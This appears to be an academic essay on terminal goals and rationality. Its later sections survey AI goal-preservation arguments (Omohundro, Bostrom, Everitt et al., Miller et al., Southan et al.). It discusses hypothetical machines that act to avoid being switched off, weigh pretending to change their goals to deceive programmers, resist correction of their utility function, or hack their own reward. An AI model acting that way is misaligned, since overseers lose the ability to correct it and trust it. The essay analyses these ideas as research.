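However, one of the usual arguments for maximising expected utility doesn't apply to hopeless goals. The argument is that someone who maximises expected utility over a long series of gambles will very probably do well on average. But the climber has only one life, and if she devotes it to a one-in-a-billion chance, she will almost certainly get nothing. The case that she must try therefore has to rest on conditions such as independence, and it isn't obvious that these are more compelling than the thought that she is allowed to stay at home.

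Neither side of this dispute requires her to change how she ranks histories. But if she ignores small chances, we can't measure her utilities by offering her very unlikely gambles. She would pay nothing for a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching the summit, which could make it look as though she no longer cared about it. We would have to offer her a larger chance, such as one in ten.

### Wishing and choosing

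In Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguished wishing from choosing. We can wish for something impossible, such as immortality, but someone who said he chose it would seem silly. We can also wish for a particular athlete to win, though we have no control over the result. And we wish to be healthy, but choose the things that will make us healthy.

The next chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics* describes how people look for a way to achieve an end. They take the end for granted and work back through the means to something they can do now. If they reach an impossible step, such as needing money they can't get, they give up the search. Aristotle counts something as possible if our friends could do it for us, so the climber shouldn't give up just because she can't carry all the ropes herself.

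Aristotle says that people give up the search when the goal proves impossible, but he doesn't say that they give up the wish. In his sense, a wish is part of how a person ranks histories, while a choice is part of what she is trying to do. A spectator who wishes for an athlete to win cares about the result but can't affect it, just as the climber's training doesn't affect whether the helicopter comes.

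The spectator may want the athlete to win for its own sake, which is all that a terminal goal requires, even though we wouldn't ordinarily call the victory his goal. He would probably cheer louder if he thought it would help. If he wouldn't, even when cheering was fair and required no sacrifice, we might doubt that he really wanted the athlete to win. So it seems reasonable to count a wish as a terminal goal if the person would act on it when she could make a difference without sacrificing too much. A wish for immortality can meet this standard, since someone who wants to live forever would take a safe elixir if one existed.

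A self-contradictory wish can't meet this condition, because no action could affect whether it is fulfilled. The climber who wants to be alone on the summit beside her brother may have two wishes, one for solitude and one for his company. If so, she would act on either one.

### Intending what you believe impossible

Aristotle's claim about choice has a modern counterpart in the debate over intention. According to Buckwalter and colleagues, Robert Audi held that you can intend to do something only if you believe you probably will. Alfred Mele required only that you not believe you probably won't. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* says that few philosophers would say someone intends to win a lottery if she thinks her chance is about one in a million. Cohen and Levesque's agent also fits this tradition, because it can't choose what it believes will never happen.

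Other philosophers have described apparent counterexamples. Anscombe's prisoner is determined not to break. Thalberg's lifeguard tries to revive a swimmer she wrongly believes is beyond saving. Kirk Ludwig's driver, who has blocked in an angry neighbour, tries to start his own car although he believes the battery is dead.

The driver has a good reason to turn the key even if the car has no chance of starting, because trying may calm the neighbour. The prisoner may care about staying loyal to his country for as long as he can. In both cases, a utility function could recommend the attempt for a reason other than success. Defenders of the traditional view can also say that these people intend only to try.

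Buckwalter and colleagues tested whether people ordinarily think someone can intend to do something she believes is impossible. They gave each of 540 Americans one of five stories in which a character says she will do something she believes is either possible or impossible. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement that she intended to do it was 6.32 when she believed it possible and 5.25 when she believed it impossible, both above the midpoint of 4.

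In a second experiment, a physicist called Sabrina believes that a mathematical proof is impossible but says that she will solve it. When participants chose between "does intend" and "does not intend", 94 per cent said that she intended to solve it, but when they chose between "actually does intend" and "is only telling herself she intends", only 46 per cent said that she actually did. That figure rose to 82 per cent when the researchers added that Sabrina cancels all her other work to concentrate on the proof.

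Sabrina behaves as we would expect of someone who cares enormously about the proof and thinks she has a tiny chance of success. Participants had to answer that she believed it impossible, but some may have thought she had a little hope left. The researchers acknowledge that people find it hard to accept that something is completely impossible, even in a story. They also say their results don't show whether it is rational to intend what you believe is impossible. The experiments are good evidence that ordinary speakers will say someone intends to do what that person calls impossible, but weaker evidence that anyone can intend it without any hope at all.

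### When the thing wanted isn't in the new model

After the rockfall, the climber still knows what it would mean to reach the summit, but if she learns that the mountain never existed and was only a mapmaker's mistake, her picture of the world no longer includes what she wanted.

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) studies a general form of this problem. An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains and how it behaves. Suppose an agent with a classical model of physics wants to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it understands as a certain movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model that may not include atoms. Its utility function is defined over states of the old model, so the agent can't yet tell which states of the new one it should prefer. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

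Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the agent's utility function over what it senses, since its senses stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because programmers care about the outside world and because the agent might tamper with its own signals.

His method instead translates the utility function from the old model to the new one. It matches each state of the new model to one or more states of the old one and gives each match a probability. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states it matches, weighted by those probabilities.

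In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it stays put if it walks into an end wall. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers the corridor has five squares.

A program searches for two maps, one from the new model to the old and one from the old to the new. It translates a square from the new model into the old one, works out what a step would do there, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's prediction. It then does the same in the other direction. It also checks whether both models predict the same thing about what the agent would see. The program starts with random maps and makes small changes that reduce the total mismatch until it can't improve any further. The table below shows how the best of ten runs matched the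 squares, with probabilities rounded. The last column applies the same map to an agent that had wanted to stand on the third square.

| New square | Matching old square | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent that wanted to stand at the right end of the corridor still wants to, as most people would expect. De Blanc allows that it could conceivably want to stand one step short of the end instead, because the corridor is longer than it thought.

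The goal of the agent that wanted the third square is harder to translate. In the old corridor, that square was one step from the right end and two steps from the left. In the new corridor, the fourth square is one step from the right end and the third is two steps from the left. The map sends the agent to the fourth square, but its original utility function gives no reason to prefer one description over the other.

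The match is also imperfect. In the new model, stepping right from the third square always leads to the fourth. If we instead translate the third square into the old model, step right there and translate back, we get the fourth square with probability about 0.36 and the fifth with probability about 0.5. No pair of maps can make a four-square corridor behave exactly like a five-square one, so the designer has to decide which mismatches matter most.

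The designer also has to decide how long to search, because the program stopped at different maps on different runs. Giving the third new square a utility of 0.5 is another choice. It treats a partial match like a gamble, though an agent might think half-matching its goal was worth nothing. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

Whether the agent still has the same goal depends partly on when it acquired the rule for translating its utility function into a new model. De Blanc suggests that, before switching the agent on, programmers could translate its utility function into every model it might adopt. The function would then already cover a five-square corridor, and discovering the fifth square would change the agent's beliefs but not its values. If the agent gets the rule only after the discovery, the translation preserves its goal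 if it would have wanted the fourth square had it considered a longer corridor beforehand. If it had no preference between the third and fourth squares because it had never distinguished them, the translation adds to its values.

The method is least convincing when what someone wants doesn't exist. Suppose a man wants Zeus to be pleased, and believes that Zeus sends fine weather when pleased. He then learns that Zeus doesn't exist and that fine weather comes with high air pressure. De Blanc's measure of mismatch becomes infinite if an event has a positive probability in the old model but zero probability in the translated prediction. So if Zeus had some chance of being pleased in the man's old model, some state of his new model has to count, at least partly, as Zeus being pleased. High air pressure is the obvious candidate, because it comes with the same weather.

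The man would then value high air pressure for its own sake, and few believers would say that was what they had wanted. He would more likely conclude that there is nobody to please and stop making sacrifices, though he might still wish there were someone to please.

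## Is it irrational to give up a terminal goal that could still be achieved?

The man who stops making sacrifices to Zeus loses nothing, because there was never a Zeus to please. But a climber who loses interest in a mountain she could still climb has, by her earlier standard, given up something she could have had. Several writers on AI have argued that an ideally rational agent wouldn't let this happen.

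### Why an agent would keep its goals

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) predicted that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. The reason is the one Muehlhauser took from Bostrom: an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later. Bostrom suggests that for some agents, keeping their final goals matters more than surviving. A program that can copy itself needn't care what happens to any particular copy, as long as some copy goes on pursuing the goal. Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it makes the tendency sound like an urge, and people can have good reason to do something, such as filling out a tax return, without having a drive to do it.

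One participant in an online discussion illustrated the argument with a numerical example. A machine that values only paperclips is considering whether to value stored energy instead. It predicts that if it changes, it will have 10³⁰ paperclips and 10³⁰ megajoules of stored energy by the time it has used up the galaxy. If it doesn't change, it will have 10³² paperclips. The machine has to choose using its current function, which counts only paperclips, so it compares 10³⁰ with 10³² and keeps its goal without needing a separate wish to do so.

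Another participant objected that an agent that understood its own code perfectly could compare utility functions and adopt whichever gave it the highest score. The reply was that the machine is trying to make paperclips, not to get a high score, and it won't make as many if it turns into something that wants energy. The change might look excellent when judged by the new function, but the machine has no reason to judge by that function yet.

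The argument only covers changes that an agent can foresee and either choose or prevent. A climber who gradually loses interest over the summer hasn't chosen to give up her goal. She might have been irrational in June if she foresaw the change and could easily have prevented it. By September, the argument gives her no reason to regain her interest, because she no longer ranks the climb above the alternatives.

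### When changing a goal serves it

Bostrom allows several exceptions. If others can see what an agent wants, it may do better by wanting something else. For example, an agent that nobody trusts to keep its side of a bargain could adopt keeping its word as a final goal, and let its partners check that it has. An agent may also change its goals to please or thwart others who care what those goals are. It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as being motivated by compassion. And if part of a utility function takes up a lot of memory and will probably never affect a decision, the agent may be better off deleting it.

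He also discusses people who decide to have a child. Someone may not particularly like children, but expect to love her own child for its own sake once it is born. She may already want to become a person who cares about somebody else in that way, or she may want the experience of being a parent, which brings new values with it. In either case, her current values give her a reason to acquire new ones.

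An agent can sometimes achieve a terminal goal more fully by temporarily giving it up. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives an example in *Instrumental Convergence?*, where an agent called Sia wants only to push the left of two buttons as many times as possible. Pushing it makes her want only to push the right one, and pushing the right one makes her want only to push the left one again. If she pushes the left button first, she will then alternate, so she will push it five times in ten pushes. If she refuses ever to lose her goal, she can't push the left button at all.

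Gallow asks what Sia, a hypothetical superintelligent AI, would probably do if her desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. He finds that instrumental rationality makes her somewhat biased towards preserving her desires, as Bostrom expected, but this bias needn't make preservation more likely than not. He also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would be useful to him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an agent could do better if it kept its goal and still decide that keeping it would require giving up too much.

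*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops the exception about other agents. In its story, a machine that wants only paperclips becomes about as intelligent as its programmers, who worry that it will eventually turn them into paperclips. The machine considers promising to look after them, but the programmers can work out that it would break the promise once it no longer feared being turned off. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want.

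Suppose the machine has a 10 per cent chance of staying on if it doesn't change, and would then make a million paperclips. If it changes, it will certainly stay on, but will spend half its effort on the programmers and make only 500,000. By its original utility function, changing is worth 500,000 paperclips and staying the same is worth 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000.

Miller and colleagues argue that adopting a new utility function can be the best thing a machine can do by its original one, because rewriting the function is itself behaviour that other agents respond to. The change normally helps only if the machine cares how others treat it and they can see at least part of its utility function. If the machine could fool its programmers, it would do even better by pretending to change. In the story, the machine considers this but decides that they would probably catch it.

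An agent that changes its goals only when its present utility function approves can still end up working against its original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance. Each adopts a function that gives half its weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks, because both expect this to produce more of what they originally wanted. A powerful machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens them with war unless they adopt its preferences. They calculate that peace would let them make enough extra thumbtacks to outweigh having no paperclips, so agreeing is the right choice by their shared function. Once they agree, the former paperclip maximiser hates paperclips.

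The paperclip maximiser could have prevented this by making the first change on condition that it would never make another that was worse by its original function. It had a reason to set that condition only while it still had that function.

In all these cases, the agent changes its goal because the change serves its present goals. They differ from the case of a climber who could still reach the summit and still wants to, but decides for no further reason to stop wanting it.

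### Agents that can rewrite themselves

On this account, a rational agent will keep its goals if it evaluates a change by its current goals and correctly predicts what it would do afterwards. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines what happens if it does only one of these, or neither. In the paper's model, an agent chooses at each step what to do in the world and which utility function it will have next. Each step of a history gets a score between 0 and 1, and the agent adds up the scores, giving less weight to later steps.

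They define three types of agent:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each step by the utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent scores every step by its present function, but predicts its future as if rewriting itself would make no difference to how it acts.
- A *realistic* agent also scores every step by its present function, but predicts that it will act on whatever function it has at the time.

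Suppose a machine makes paperclips for two days. Its function scores each day by the share of that day's order it fills, and the most it can manage is 0.6. On the first day it will fill 0.6 of the order in any case. That day it can also rewrite its function so that every day scores 1, whatever happens. If it did, it would have no reason to work on the second day, and we can suppose that it would sit idle. In the model, the new function already applies to the step on which the agent adopts it. Ignoring the lower weight on later steps, the machine would evaluate its two options like this:

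| Type of agent | Keep the function | Rewrite it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Rewrite |
| Ignorant | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 | Keep |

The hedonistic machine rewrites itself because it will be easier to satisfy afterwards. The ignorant machine gives no weight to this, but it fails to predict that it would stop working, so it might rewrite itself by accident. Only the realistic machine predicts that a rewrite would leave the second order unfilled and counts this as a loss.

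Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of these results. It is optimal for a hedonistic agent to adopt a function that gives every situation the highest score. In their example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface and, instead of a move, submits a command that sets its utility to 1 forever. The participant who thought that a machine would choose whichever function gave it the most points was imagining a hedonistic agent. An ignorant agent is always indifferent to whether it rewrites itself. If a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version will make choices that are just as good by the original function.

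The last result doesn't rule out every rewrite. Suppose a machine's goal is to make paperclips without killing anyone, and it knows that no action it could take would make more paperclips by killing someone. It could delete the words about killing and behave as well as before. Everitt and colleagues let the agent settle such ties in any way, and prove that it will still make only harmless changes. In an earlier proof, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard assumed that an agent rewrites itself only for a strict gain, since a change without improvement isn't worth the effort, so his agent would keep the words about killing.

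The theorem is a weaker argument for goal preservation than it may appear. Everitt and colleagues judge an agent's performance by its original utility function, which is exactly what a realistic agent tries to maximise, so they call it nearly tautological that such an agent performs well. Designers who want a stable agent should build a realistic one, though they may regret it if they got the original function wrong, since the agent will resist having it corrected. The theorem shows which agents keep their goals, but not that an agent of another type would be irrational.

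### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that giving up a terminal goal that could still be achieved need not be irrational. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to your ends) from ends-rationality (choosing your ends for good reasons). Omohundro and Bostrom want their prediction to hold for agents with almost any ends, including pointless ones, so they can rely only on means-rationality. They can therefore call someone irrational for giving up a goal only if she fails to take the means to a goal she has. Southan and colleagues argue that giving up a goal never involves such a failure.

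In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to abandon this goal, and on Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. She never failed at the goal while she had it, because nobody offered her cake on Monday and she had given up the goal by Tuesday.

Southan and colleagues accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that keeping it is usually rational. They deny only that giving up the goal is irrational. They also don't predict that intelligent machines will abandon their goals. A machine might be unable to change its goals, or its training might have given it goals that it tends to protect. We would then expect it to keep its goals because of how it was made, but we couldn't infer this from its rationality alone.

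Southan and colleagues consider the delay objection, which says that Ronya made her mistake on Monday night, when she still had the goal and set herself up to fail at it. They agree that it normally violates means-rationality to ensure now that you will lack the means to your goal later. If Ronya had arranged on Monday to have her jaw wired shut, she would have wanted the cake on Tuesday and been unable to eat it. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. If Ronya abandons the goal, she no longer has it when she turns down the cake, so she hasn't failed at anything.

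A critic answered with a simplified version of another of their examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish the wall. She doesn't press the button. The critic says that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is failing to do something she knows is necessary for it. It doesn't matter whether she will still care on the second day, because someone is means-irrational when they fail to take the necessary means, and this can happen long before the goal itself fails.

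This seems right. If Marian poured away her only tin of paint on the first day, we wouldn't wait until the second day to call it a mistake. Southan and colleagues' exception also covers more than they need it to. Suppose Marian, instead of ignoring the button, takes a slow poison that will kill her overnight. She will have no goals on the second day, so on their reasoning she won't have failed at any goal she has at the time. It would follow that means-rationality never gives anyone with an unfinished wall a reason to avoid dying. They could accept this, or say that the dead keep their goals in some sense, as Parfit might say of the woman who wants her estate to go to charity. But most people would think Marian made a mistake in taking the poison, given that she wanted her wall painted.

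### Failing at a goal and not achieving it

Part of the dispute is about what a goal is. Southan told one reader that a goal is an end an agent intends to bring about, and another reader objected that something an agent pursues without desiring it is hardly a goal. If a goal is only an intention, then plausibly an agent is required to pursue it only while she has it. For example, we don't usually say that someone who cancels a trip has failed to go on it.

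The charge of irrationality is harder to avoid if Ronya's goal is a ranking of histories. If she ranks histories in which she eats Tuesday's cake above those in which she declines it, then abandoning the goal on Monday night leads to a history she ranks lower. Southan suggested that Ronya could evaluate the future by her current goal and still think that failing at it won't matter in a future where she no longer has it. One reader had described her goal as minimizing the number of times she is offered cake and doesn't eat it. He counted no failures if she keeps the goal and one if she abandons it. Southan counted none in either case, because if she abandons the goal, she no longer has it when she refuses the cake on Tuesday.

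On Southan's count, Ronya is indifferent only if all she wants is to avoid failures. But people with goals usually want to succeed. If she keeps the goal, she will eat one piece of cake that she wanted, and if she abandons it, she will eat none. If she values success more than having no goal, she should keep the goal, even if losing it would count as cancelling a desire rather than frustrating it. She has a reason to abandon it only when success is unlikely enough, as it was for the climber who visited the hypnotist.

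One reader doubted that anybody could state precisely what an agent with an unprotected terminal goal would be maximising. If the agent adds up how well things go at each moment by the goals it has at that moment, it will rewrite itself as soon as it can to want something very easy. That makes it one of Everitt's hedonistic agents, which neither preserve their goals nor are indifferent to losing them. The same discussion produced a better example of indifference, but only for a very short-sighted machine. If a machine cares only about the next step, and it can make ten paperclips in that step whether or not it turns into a machine that values cakes, both options score ten. If it cares about all the paperclips it will ever make, or even plans one step further ahead, turning into a machine that values cakes would mean fewer paperclips.

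### Two readings of the same requirement

Most philosophers agree that something is wrong with a student who intends to become a doctor, believes that she has to sit an exam first, and doesn't intend to sit it. They disagree about what rationality requires of her. On the narrow-scope reading, as long as she intends the end, becoming a doctor, she must intend the means, sitting the exam. On the wide-scope reading, rationality requires only that she not intend the end without intending the means. She can meet this requirement by deciding to sit the exam or by giving up on medicine.

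The wide reading is attractive when the end is bad. If a man intends to murder his neighbour and believes he needs poison, it would be odd to say that rationality requires him to buy it, when he could drop the plan. The objection is that it seems too lenient. A student who gives up medicine only because she can't be bothered to register for the exam meets the requirement as well as one who registers.

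The wide reading doesn't excuse Marian, though it may seem to be what Southan and colleagues need because it allows an agent to comply by abandoning her goal. When she decides not to press the button, she still has the goal, and she won't lose it until that night. For the rest of the day, she has an end and refuses what she believes to be a necessary means to it, which both readings forbid. To comply with the wide reading, she would have to give up the goal by the time she decided not to press the button.

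Suppose that she can drop any goal at will, without needing a button, and one morning she drops the goal of painting the wall. On the wide reading, she has done nothing wrong. Even if keeping the goal was a necessary means to painting the wall, she can always comply with a requirement to take the means to a goal by not having that goal.

On the narrow reading, it does help. Just before she dropped the goal, she was required to take every necessary means to a blue wall. If keeping the goal was one of those means, she was required to keep it, so dropping it broke the requirement. Otherwise, the requirement disappeared along with the goal. So in this version of the case, the defender of goal preservation needs two controversial claims: that the narrow reading is correct, and that a goal can be a means to its own achievement. In the version with the button, only the second claim is in dispute.

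Unlike the wide reading, expected utility theory doesn't let Marian avoid irrationality simply by dropping the goal. It treats dropping the goal as another option and scores it by the utility function she has when she chooses. If a blue wall is worth 1 and an unpainted one 0, and she will certainly finish the wall if she keeps the goal, then keeping it scores 1 and dropping it scores 0. To drop it, she has to choose the option she ranks lower at that moment. The timing problem is therefore a difficulty for anyone who bases goal preservation only on a requirement to take the means to one's ends, but less of one for someone who starts from agents that maximise expected utility over whole histories.

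Usually, though, people find that they care less about a final end before they decide whether to give it up. If Marian has already lost interest in the wall by the time she puts her brushes away, a blue wall is no longer worth 1 to her, and stopping doesn't violate expected utility theory. She may still have made a different kind of mistake. Southan points out that if having a goal is good for someone, giving it up can make her worse off even if it isn't means-irrational. Someone whose life was happier when she had ambitions might have good reason to look for a new one. This reason wouldn't apply to a machine without well-being.

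### Once the goal is finished

The argument for preserving a terminal goal depends on what the agent would lose, by its present standard, if it gave the goal up. The machine in the online discussion would lose 10³² − 10³⁰ paperclips, and Marian would lose a blue wall. Both could still achieve their goals, but an agent that has already finished a goal may lose nothing by giving it up.

Once the climber is certain that she has stood on the summit, which is worth 10 to her, keeping the goal and deleting it both score 10 by the goal's own standard, so a realistic agent could do either. An agent that followed Hibbard's rule would keep the goal, but only because it never changes itself without a strict gain. For the same reason, it would not restore the goal if someone else had deleted it.

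Even a slight disadvantage to keeping the goal would be enough reason to give it up. Bostrom makes this exception for goals that take up memory. Miller and colleagues give the example of a machine that has one goal if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. When the machine proves the conjecture, half of its utility function becomes irrelevant. It doesn't need to delete that half, but it could do so to save space. People may do something similar when they stop thinking about ambitions they fulfilled long ago.

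Replacing a finished goal differs from deleting it because the new goal can take time from the agent's other goals. The climber also wants to learn the cello suite, and a season of practice is worth 0.5 to her. If she replaces the summit with sailing, she will spend the season at sea. By her present ranking she gains nothing from sailing and loses 0.5, so she has a reason to refuse the new goal even though she has no reason to keep the old one. If she had no other goals, she would neither gain nor lose by her present ranking if she took up sailing, so we couldn't predict from her old goal what she would want next.

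Critics of Southan and colleagues say that Marian should press the button because the wall won't get painted otherwise. If she had already finished painting it, and didn't mind what happened to it afterwards, both sides could agree that she would have no reason to press.

An agent has some reason to keep a goal if she doubts that she has achieved it. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the climber stopped at a false summit and, if she did, a 10 per cent chance that a photograph will prove it. If she still has the goal when she sees the photograph, she can spend the next season training, which is worth 2, instead of playing the cello, which is worth 0.5. Counting only that season, keeping the goal is worth 0.01 × 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.0015. She should keep it if that takes less than 0.0015 of effort or attention, and delete it if it takes more.

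If an agent loses nothing by keeping its goal, any such chance makes it irrational to give the goal up. Everitt and colleagues assume that their agents give at least some probability to every possible next observation, and their proof depends on this. If a new goal would lead the agent to act worse by the original standard after even one of those observations, switching to it has strictly lower expected utility than keeping the original. An agent that always gives some probability to seeing a photograph it could still act on will therefore keep a goal it has almost certainly finished.

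This reason disappears if the agent can't affect the photograph. Once Mickey's broom is sure that its noon deadline has passed, it loses nothing by the goal's own standard if someone deletes the goal, whether or not the cauldron was full in time.
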